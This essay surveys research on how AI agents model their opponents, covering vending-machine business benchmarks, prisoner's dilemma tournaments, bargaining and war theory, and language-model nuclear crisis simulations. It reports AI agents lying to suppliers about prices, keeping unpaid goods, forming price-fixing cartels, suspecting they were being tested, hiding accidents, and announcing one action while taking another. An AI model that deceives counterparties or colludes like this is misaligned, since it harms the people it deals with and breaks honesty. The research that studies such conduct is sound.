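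The July round is weak evidence for the opposite. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where each model runs its business alone, Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol ($11,182 against $9,619), but it finished behind Sol in the Arena. Sol may have handled its rivals better, but the margins of error on the solo scores are $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,338 for Sol, so it isn't certain that Opus 5 was better at running the business alone.

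### False quotes

The best-documented deceptions in these tests targeted simulated suppliers, and the examples with Opus 5.5 come from games it played alone. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This matters because models often misremember prices.

On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The 26% saving depended entirely on the new supplier's false belief. In another run, the same model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices.

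These cases fit the definition of exploitation better than anything in Project Deal. Opus 5.5 knew the true price, the supplier did not, and the lie only made sense if the supplier would act on it. But citing a competing offer to bring down a price is a standard haggling tactic, so a model could reproduce it from its training text and get the same discount without working out what this particular supplier believed. The supplier also understood its customer poorly, since it matched the quote instead of asking to see an invoice.

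Lying did not distinguish the successful models from the others. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average of any model running a machine alone, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second and was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and finished slightly behind Opus 5.5 in the Arena.

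### Exploiting cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma

Simple games make it easier to see what a model is responding to. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier examples.

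Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of ten simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other player, and the kinds of player that scored above average gained copies at the expense of the rest. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, and the models were given this probability. Three of the tournaments used the same pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and differed only in that probability.

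| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate | Copies in the last phase, Gemini and GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 and 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 and 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 and 0 |

When matches were very short, Gemini almost always defected and took over two thirds of the population. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than usual, never defecting first in that tournament, and died out.

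Gemini certainly profited from cooperators here, but it didn't need to know that they were cooperators. Suppose a match continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and the other player uses tit-for-tat. Ignoring the tournament's cap of 30 rounds, the expected total scores are

$$\text{always cooperate: } \frac{3}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{always defect: } 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

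If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, $\delta$ is 0.9, and against a player who retaliates, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. With a 75% chance, $\delta$ is 0.25, and cooperating earns 4 points and defecting 5.33. Defecting then earns more whether or not the other player retaliates. Gemini's play fits this reasoning, since from the second round on it defected regardless of what had happened in the previous round. A very simple program could play this way, so GPT-4o mini's losses did not come from Gemini having a better model of it.

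Gemini's behaviour in longer matches looks more like exploitation, because it usually kept defecting after it had defected and the other player had cooperated. It went back to cooperating only 20% of the time when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and 13% of the time when the chance was 25%. GPT-4o mini went back to cooperating 33% and 56% of the time, respectively.

Gemini's and OpenAI's models mentioned the opponent about equally often in their written reasons, in 77% and 75% of them respectively. Gemini's models referred to how long the match might last in 95% of their reasons, compared with 76% for OpenAI's. A breakdown by tournament in the same paper gives lower figures for match length, about 70% and 58%, but Gemini's is still higher. Judging by these reasons, Gemini's models thought about their opponent no more than the OpenAI models they exploited did, but thought more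 about the length of the match. This isn't conclusive, because Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that what models write can leave out things that influence them.

One player in the tournaments did explicitly model its opponents, because Payne and Alloui-Cros programmed it to. It worked out which of four simple strategies its opponent was most likely using and chose the best reply. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it grew from two copies to seven, more than any other player. When the chance was 75%, it had died out by the fourth phase. Identifying an opponent helps far less when the match will probably end after one round, because there is little time to use the information.

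The last tournament added a third language model, Claude 3 Haiku, and dropped all the simple programs except this one and a random player. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. After cooperating with a partner that defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Even though it forgave defection most often, Claude ended with five copies, compared with three for GPT-4o mini and six for Gemini. Every model in these tournaments is now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of how a current Gemini or Claude would play.

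### Profit targets, small samples and simulated stakes

Vending-Bench tells agents to make as much money as possible and scores them on nothing else, so it is fair to object that corner-cutting is unsurprising. A profit target may be necessary for this behaviour, but it isn't enough to produce it, because the models in each Arena round had the same target and behaved differently. GPT-5.5 never accepted a price pact in games where Fable 5 kept offering them, and Opus 5.5 refused to collude where Opus 5 had not. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts also told every model to maximise its score, but GPT-4o mini kept cooperating until it went extinct.

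This objection applies less to Project Deal. Its agents followed the wishes of real people, some of whom cared more about being pleasant than about price, and the stronger model still got better prices.

Small samples are a more serious problem for the Arena, where each round has only a handful of games. Andon Labs knew this and ran 24 more games in other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that wide would still appear about one time in ten. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded thousands of decisions but ran each tournament once, so their cooperation rates are much more trustworthy than the final numbers of copies. Project Deal has the most solid statistics of the three, with 782 deals, but its 69 participants were all volunteers employed by the company that makes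 the agents.

Models may also behave badly because they know nothing is at stake. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". But it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it because it could pass as "market stabilization". So Fable 5 had other excuses besides the game not being real.

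Suspicion can also make a model more timid. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 ran a vending machine alone for a year while wondering whether it was being tested. It recalled details from the benchmark's paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Tests like this may therefore overstate or understate what a model would do to a real counterpart, depending on the model.

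The obvious remedy is to run experiments with real stakes. Only one of Project Deal's four markets had them, and every agent in that market was Opus, so the price gaps between Opus and Haiku come partly or wholly from deals that nobody carried out. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* goes further and has AIs invent businesses and compete for profit in the real world. The businesses it lists have made between zero and four sales each, and all are losing money. Same Day Funeral Programs, for example, has lost $503 after two sales. With so little trade, the benchmark can't yet show whether agents treat each other any better when the money is real.

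## How modelling an opponent can start or widen a conflict

A seller that undercuts a price pact may set off a price war in which every seller earns less than before. This is a conflict in the wide sense because the outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier. Escalation is a narrower term for a sequence of moves in which each side responds to the other's move with a more harmful or dangerous one, as language models playing rival nations have done in war games.

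Conflict can occur without escalation, as when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent fail to agree on a price. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Agents can deplete a lake by each taking too much, without reacting to each other, but Hammond and colleagues add that agents in such situations often respond to overuse by taking more themselves, which escalates the conflict.

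None of this requires theory of mind, but an agent's model of its opponent can make a conflict more likely by encouraging bluffs, fear of attack, suspicion or threats. A better model can sometimes de-escalate the same conflict.

### Bluffing about strength

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, since fighting destroys things they could have shared. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 points, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10 points. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If $p$ is A's chance of winning and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, the range for A's share $x$ is

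$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so such a deal exists as long as fighting has a cost and the sides can divide the prize.

They may still miss it, because A knows things about itself that B doesn't. Suppose A is either weak, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. B makes one offer, and A accepts unless it expects more from fighting.

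| | A is weak | A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected points from fighting | 50 | 70 |
| B's expected points from fighting | 30 | 10 |
| B offers 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 |
| B offers 50 | A accepts, B keeps 50 | A fights, B expects 10 |

Offering 70 is safe but expensive. If B thinks A is weak with probability $q$, offering 50 earns B an average of

$$50q + 10(1-q) = 10 + 40q$$

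which is more than 30 once $q$ exceeds one half. At $q = 0.7$, B expects 38 points from the low offer, so it gambles, and war follows 30% of the time. B hasn't made a mistake. It does better on average by accepting some risk of war.

This war would not happen if B knew A's type, because B would offer 50 to a weak A and 70 to a strong one. B's average would rise from 38 points to 44. A would gain nothing, since B would still offer each type only what that type could get by fighting. If B had cautiously offered 70 to everyone, a weak A would lose 20 points when B learned its type.

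If A is weak, it therefore has a reason to bluff, because it would get 70 points instead of 50 if B believed A was strong. But B can work this out too, so it has to ignore A's claim to be strong even when the claim is true. Fearon shows that in a model like this one, statements that don't themselves change either side's payoff leave the risk of war unchanged.

In Fearon's main historical example, July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders largely discounted the warnings. They correctly saw that Russia had a reason to bluff, but the warnings were sincere.

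A side can make its warning more believable by doing something that a weaker side would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops. But the actions that best show a willingness to fight often create a real risk of fighting. The deposits in the valve example worked this way.

Sometimes a side can't reveal its strength without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders expected to win easily, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan could not explain why its chances were better than Russia thought without revealing how it planned to fight. A purchasing agent has a similar problem if its strong position depends on a cheap supplier that the other side could also approach.

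Better modelling helps here only if it rests on evidence that A can't fake. If B only gets better at guessing what A wants it to believe, B may become more dismissive of honest warnings. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could act as mediators, and a mediator that both sides trusted could examine their secrets and propose a division without revealing them.

Overconfidence can also remove the bargaining range. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.8 and B thinks it would win with probability 0.6, A demands at least 70 points and B at least 50, which together exceed the prize. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds, but real agents, including AI agents, may draw different conclusions from the same facts.

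### Striking first out of fear

In a chapter first published in 1958, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

The table below gives your points in a game of this kind. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

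| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 10 | −20 |
| **You strike** | 8 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. If the rival strikes with probability $p$, waiting is worth $10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$ and striking is worth $8(1-p) = 8 - 8p$. Striking is better when

$$8 - 8p > 10 - 30p, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%$$

Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the rival is an aggressor who will strike whatever you do. At that risk, waiting is better than striking first. But you also see an independent 5% chance that the rival has mistaken you for an aggressor and will strike in self-defence. This raises the total chance of an attack to $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$, which in this example is high enough to make striking first the better choice. If the rival reasons the same way about you, both of you attack even though neither wanted a war.

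Adding the suspicion that the rival thinks you suspect it, again at 5%, raises the total to about 14%. Schelling considered a series like this but wasn't satisfied with it, because each new probability is a separate guess that nothing in the situation determines. He then built a model in which both sides know how likely each is to attack by mistake or irrationally. In that model, fear can make the risk of war jump suddenly. With the payoffs above, if one side has a 9% chance of attacking by mistake and the other has none, both choose to wait and the risk of war is 9%. At 10%, the side with no chance of attacking by mistake strikes to protect itself, the other side expects this and strikes too, and war is certain.

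Fearon doubts that two states would have trouble avoiding war if both preferred peace and could talk. He also cites Robert Powell's argument that this spiral of fear doesn't arise between rational adversaries. Talking helps because a side that promises to wait does best by keeping its promise if it expects the rival to believe it and wait too. But a promise alone doesn't show that a side will wait. A side that has decided to strike would make the same promise, since it gets 8 points if the rival waits and nothing if the rival strikes.

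The second 5% in the example came from not knowing what the rival believed. An agent that considers only whether the rival is an aggressor would wait, but one that also considers what the rival thinks of it would strike. If that agent then learned that the rival trusted it, it would wait too. In this example, reasoning about the rival's beliefs leads to war when the agent is unsure of them, and an accurate view of them would prevent it.

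For this reason, Schelling argued that letting a rival see that you aren't planning an attack can matter more than keeping military secrets. He also recommended protecting each side's weapons so that a surprise attack gains little. Suppose such protection reduces the payoff for striking a waiting rival from 8 points to 0, and the loss from being struck from 20 points to 5. Striking first is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival will attack is above two thirds.

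A more sensitive warning system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms, any of which might lead its owner to attack the other side. The other side responds by making its own system more sensitive. Schelling found that both sides could be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check how much evidence the other will require before it acts. He suggested that a richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system. Companies would face a similar problem if their security agents cut off each other's access at the first sign of an intrusion.

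An advantage to striking first also makes bargaining harder. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did, and fighting still costs each side 10 of the 100 points. A needs at least 65 points to hold back, and B needs at least 45. These add up to more than 100, so no division satisfies both, even though, whichever side attacked, some division would have left both better off than the war. Fearon doubts that leaders reasoned this starkly even in 1914. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of safe deals and so leave less room for bluffs and misjudgements.

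### Mistaking fear for hostility

Robert Jervis described a related problem in his spiral model, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A country arms because it feels insecure, and its neighbour feels threatened and arms in response. Each takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility, partly because it knows its own weapons are defensive and assumes the other side knows this too.

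Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a rival is an aggressor, who would certainly arm. A peaceful rival that is afraid of you would arm 80% of the time. If you then see the rival arming, the chance that it is an aggressor should rise only slightly:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.8} \approx 6\%$$

But if you assume that everyone knows you are harmless, you might expect a peaceful rival to arm only 10% of the time, and the same calculation then gives 34%. In the surprise-attack game, striking is the better choice when the estimate is above 9.1%, so you would strike because of this mistake when the correct estimate would have led you not to. Language models made a similar error in Rocca and colleagues' word game when they treated private knowledge as shared.

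Recognising the rival's fear fixes the mistake only if your initial suspicion is low. If that suspicion is 8% instead of 5%, even the correct calculation gives 9.8%, which is enough to make you strike.

Fearon objects that the spiral model usually leaves out why the two sides can't explain their intentions to each other. His account of bluffing suggests they can't because an aggressor would also say its weapons were defensive.

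Deeper reasoning can create a different kind of misreading. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated the twelve-round ultimatum game from the earlier work on deception, in which a scheming sender pretends to make random offers. They added an order-3 receiver, which knows the trick. This receiver could get better offers from a schemer by pretending to be harder to please. But it took an average of five rounds to recognise a sender that really was random, while an order-1 receiver took two.

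The order-3 receiver made a more damaging mistake with a simple sender that starts low and raises its offer after each rejection. It expected a schemer to start higher, so it decided that the low offers were random and accepted most of them. As a result, it rarely saw how the sender responded to a rejection. The order-1 receiver kept rejecting offers until they improved.

Alon and colleagues present this as a possible explanation of paranoia, but the results only partly fit. Suspicion slowed the receiver down, yet its largest losses came from accepting bad offers too easily. It became passive, and nothing escalated. The simulations show how a false belief can lead to behaviour that keeps it from being corrected, as happened with the language model that mistook tit-for-tat for a permanent defector. One way to test such a belief is to make a small concession and see whether the rival returns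 it.

The clinical evidence for a link with paranoia is also weak. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* (2014) reports that most of 38 clinical studies found no association between performance on theory of mind tests and delusions or paranoia. Those tests measure deficits, so they may miss people who read too much into others' behaviour. *Paranoia and the social representation of others* (2017) points instead to a tendency to blame other people, rather than circumstances, when something bad happens. If AI agents are similar, the hostility they initially expect may matter more than how many orders deep they reason.

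### Threats and the race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, discuss a version with these payoffs:

| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **You swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver does better on average by daring than by swerving if the chance that the other driver also dares is below one sixth. If each driver is 90% sure that the other will swerve, both dare and they crash.

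A driver who could predict the other perfectly would avoid the crash, but might not do well. If you visibly throw away your steering wheel, the other driver gets 1 point by swerving and loses 9 by carrying on, so a sensible driver swerves and you get 5 points. Your threat works because the other driver understands what you've done and responds in their own interest. The extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma relied on the same kind of partner. The threat wouldn't work on a driver who never looks at the other car.

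If the first driver to commit wins, both have a reason to commit before they know what the other has done. AI safety researchers call this a commitment race. Suppose two agents can each program a successor to demand 60% of a resource and accept nothing less, but neither can check the other's program until a day later. Both might do this on the same day, and then no agreement is possible.

Even well-meant commitments can lead to conflict. Two agents might each promise to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but measure fairness differently. Each would then think the other was demanding too much and punish it.

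The order in which the agents act might not decide the race, because an agent that predicts its rival well enough can respond to a commitment the rival hasn't made yet, and may give in to it. An agent could therefore do better by fixing its own policy before it thinks hard about its rival. That would discourage agents from modelling each other when both most need to know what the other will accept.

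AI agents may be more prone to this than people, because changing an agent's code could commit it to a course of action more firmly than a person can commit themselves. But the argument is theoretical, and it assumes that agents give in whenever that leaves them better off than resisting. Agents may instead refuse in order to protect their reputation, or because they have a policy of refusing unfair demands.

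An agent following such a policy can still accept some of the time. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and get nothing if they disagree, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. If the second agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the first expects slightly less than $5 and so gains nothing by demanding more. The second agent expects about $3.33, less than the $4 it would get by always accepting. The agents can also still disagree about what is fair. If each believes it deserves $6 and uses this rule, a demand for $6 by either one will fail about a third of the time.

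Another possible remedy is to limit agents' power to commit, but Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can use commitments to resist threats as well as to make them. An inability to commit can also cause wars, as Fearon shows with the case of a country whose rival is growing stronger.

Suppose A and B divide 100 points this year and another 100 next year. If they go to war, each side loses 10 points. The winner of a war this year takes all 200 points, while the winner of a war next year takes only that year's 100. A would win with probability 0.2 this year but 0.9 next year. By attacking now, B expects $0.8 \times 200 - 10 = 150$ points. If B waits, A can take all of next year's points, because B would expect $0.1 \times 100 - 10 = 0$ points from fighting then. Even if A gives B all 100 points this year, B gets only 100 by waiting, so it attacks now.

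Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 160 points and A 40, since A expects only 30 from a war this year. But A would have to leave B 60 points next year, when A could take them all. In this case B understands A perfectly and knows that A doesn't want a war, but it has no way to hold A to its promise.

### Programs that can read each other

AI agents might be able to make promises believable by showing each other their code. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied this idea as program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

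*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a program from earlier work by McAfee that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program get 3 points each. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so neither player can gain by switching. The players can therefore cooperate without repeated play.

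McAfee's program is fragile because a single extra blank line would make it treat a friendly program as an enemy. The theory also assumes that each player can read the other's code exactly and that the other will run that code. Even with full access to a language model's weights, it is hard to predict what the model will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave such complications to later work.

Agents can't work out which deal to choose by reading each other's code either. In an example from the same paper, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their principals to meet. In slot 1, the first principal gets 3 points and the second gets 1. In slot 2 these payoffs are reversed, and in slot 3 each gets 1. If the assistants choose different slots, neither principal gets any points.

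Suppose each assistant thinks the other's program will probably insist on its favourite slot but yield to a program that never yields. Each then submits a program that never yields, and the meeting doesn't happen. The programs could read each other, but each assistant had to choose its program before seeing the other's. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that readable code can make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive.

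### Making failed bargaining less costly

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) ask whether people who delegate a game to representatives can change their instructions so that nobody does worse, however the representatives would have played. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. The people don't need to agree on who would have won or what would have been fair.

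DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two parties who would by default fight over some territory, but could instead hold a lottery with the same odds of winning. In the earlier bargaining example, a lottery that a weak A wins with probability 0.6 is worth 60 points to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. But the two parties first have to agree on the odds, which brings back the problem of A's private information.

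Making conflict less harmful could also tempt both sides to be more aggressive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving the payoffs without changing anyone's incentives. In their example, the second driver in Chicken has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second none. The second driver would never normally concede, because swerving always gives it more points. But no other outcome is worth more than 6 points in total, so both drivers can gain by agreeing to use this option and share the 8 points.

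Each driver privately writes down "dare" or "swerve". Both have already bound themselves to do what the agreement requires for each pair of answers, including payments between them.

| What they write | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

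Every payoff $v$ has become $0.5v + 2.5$. Nobody is worse off in any row, and daring is still the better choice only if the chance that the other driver dares is below one sixth. The drivers should therefore choose as they would have without the agreement. For this to hold, mutual daring must remain bad, so if both drivers write "dare", the agreement has them really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

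Without the option to concede, the drivers have no extra points to share, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that they can still gain by involving an outside investor. The drivers agree that if both write "dare", they will swerve instead of crashing and each pay the investor 12 points, which leaves each with −9, as before. The investor pays them in advance for the right to these points. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth $24/36$, or two thirds of a point. The drivers keep the advance payment whatever happens. The scheme works only if the investor can't influence how they play.

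To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Their methods found improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, especially when players could pay each other. These results were calculated from tables of payoffs, so they don't show whether AI agents would accept the agreements or play the new game the same way as the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) also showed that for some kinds of commitment, even deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game.

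There may also be several improvements that benefit the two sides differently, so they have to bargain over which one to use. In the random games, payments tended to make this second bargaining problem harder, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which programs check whether their first choices would clash and, if so, try to renegotiate. Provided that players don't expect others to punish this willingness, each can safely agree to renegotiate up to at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. For the two assistants, that means meeting in slot 3 and getting 1 point each instead of nothing. Their total of 2 points is half the 4 they would have shared by agreeing on slot 1 or slot 2, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't generally guarantee each player more than that lowest payoff.

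## What happens when models play out crises against each other

Theories of bluffing, fear and threats explain how two agents could end up in a fight that neither wanted. Researchers have tested whether this happens with language models by putting them in charge of rival countries in simulated crises. The models usually escalate, but how far depends heavily on the rules of the simulation and the wording of the prompts.

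### The first war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days. In each run, the same language model played all eight countries. Each day it chose up to three actions per country from a list that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues scored the actions on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

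All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated early, even when no country had attacked another beforehand, and none significantly de-escalated later. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In the peaceful starting scenario, they made up about 7% of its actions, compared with about 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and none for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that models may have picked up a bias from academic writing on international relations, which deals more with how crises escalate than with how they calm down.

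*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how models and 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same crisis. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon select targets.

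The simulated people were the weakest part. Each model wrote its team's whole discussion, and the characters rarely disagreed. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. A model that predicted people's behaviour from their desires should have made those two teams behave very differently.

Neither study measured how well a model predicted its opponents, and newer models have replaced all the ones they tested.

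### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied prediction directly in a tournament where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn had three steps. Each model first assessed the situation, including how trustworthy its opponent was and how well the opponent could predict it. It then forecast the opponent's move. Finally, it publicly announced an action and privately chose the one it would take, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time.

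The models had 30 options, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and cities). They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
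| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The first four rows are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting its game against itself twice. The 14% for GPT-5.2 is two cases, and GPT-5.2 didn't choose strategic war in either. Payne's simulation included accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and accidents raised both to strategic war (1,000). Gemini was the only model that chose strategic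 war deliberately, and it did so once.

Payne's paper reports that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear alerts in 40 turns. King's College London, where Payne works, announced the weaker claim that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Opponents seldom de-escalated after the other side used a tactical nuclear weapon (18% of the time according to the paper's main text, 14% according to its appendix).

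In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any of them took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents' moves were 43 points too mild on average, and Gemini's were 55 points too harsh. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. Payne doesn't compare these forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move, so it's hard to say how much insight the forecasts required.

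Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons and to win. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", made a limited nuclear strike, and won. On the last turn, a player doesn't have to worry about what the opponent will do next. Gemini had likewise defected far more in the prisoner's dilemma when matches were short.

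### Accurate profiles and wrong forecasts

Payne concludes that the models showed "rich theory of mind". They did write a lot about each other, and much of it was right. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer that consistently did less than it announced, which was a fair summary of its play in games without a deadline.

These profiles failed when the deadline arrived. In the contest over minerals, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had been perfectly consistent for five turns and judged that it had no reason to change tactics, so it forecast another conventional attack. But Claude also knew about the deadline and that the side holding less territory at the end would get nothing. Claude was reasoning at order 0, as defined earlier, because it predicted the next move from past ones. Order 1 reasoning would have considered what GPT-5.2 wanted, and a player that wants to win has good reason to change tactics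 when it is otherwise certain to lose.

Gemini came closer to identifying the danger in another game, where it wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike. It still forecast only a threat. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap in rock-paper-scissors, where models predicted a move correctly but failed to act on the prediction. Gemini's failure came a step earlier, between describing the opponent and forecasting its move.

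Payne also describes GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. In a game where each side was told that defeat would destroy its regime, GPT-5.2 appeared restrained for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional attack. On turn 19 it launched the tactical strikes that an accident turned into strategic war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack because it expected another empty threat.

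The reputation clearly misled Gemini, but GPT-5.2 probably didn't build it for that purpose. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced tactical strikes and chose tactical strikes, so the move that did the damage matched its announcement. GPT-5.2 doesn't mention its reputation in the reasoning Payne quotes. The reasons it gives are that it is losing, the deadline is close, and it has to match the nuclear attack it expects from Gemini. This is closer to Schelling's householder and burglar than to a long-planned deception.

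The way the models treated accidents is better evidence of deception. Only the side that had an accident knew that its action was unintended, and no model ever told its opponent. After one accident, Gemini wrote that the opponent now probably believed Gemini was more willing to take risks than it was, and that Gemini would use this belief to hold on to territory. This is second-order reasoning, and the plan depends on the opponent's belief being false.

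Claude often escalated further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude couldn't control its own escalation. Payne thinks that Claude was following a deliberate strategy and that GPT-5.2 was projecting, because it valued consistency and assumed that its opponent did too. De Weerd and colleagues' simple agents made a similar error about their opponents' learning speed. But it was reasonable to suspect incompetence, because accidents pushed players further than they intended in 18 of the 21 games.

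### How much of this came from the procedure

The models thought about each other's minds because the procedure told them to. Every turn, they had to rate the opponent's honesty, say how well the opponent could predict them, and forecast the opponent's next move. They then had to justify their own action by comparing it with that forecast. Payne ran no games without these steps, so the tournament can't show whether thinking about the opponent made the models more or less aggressive.

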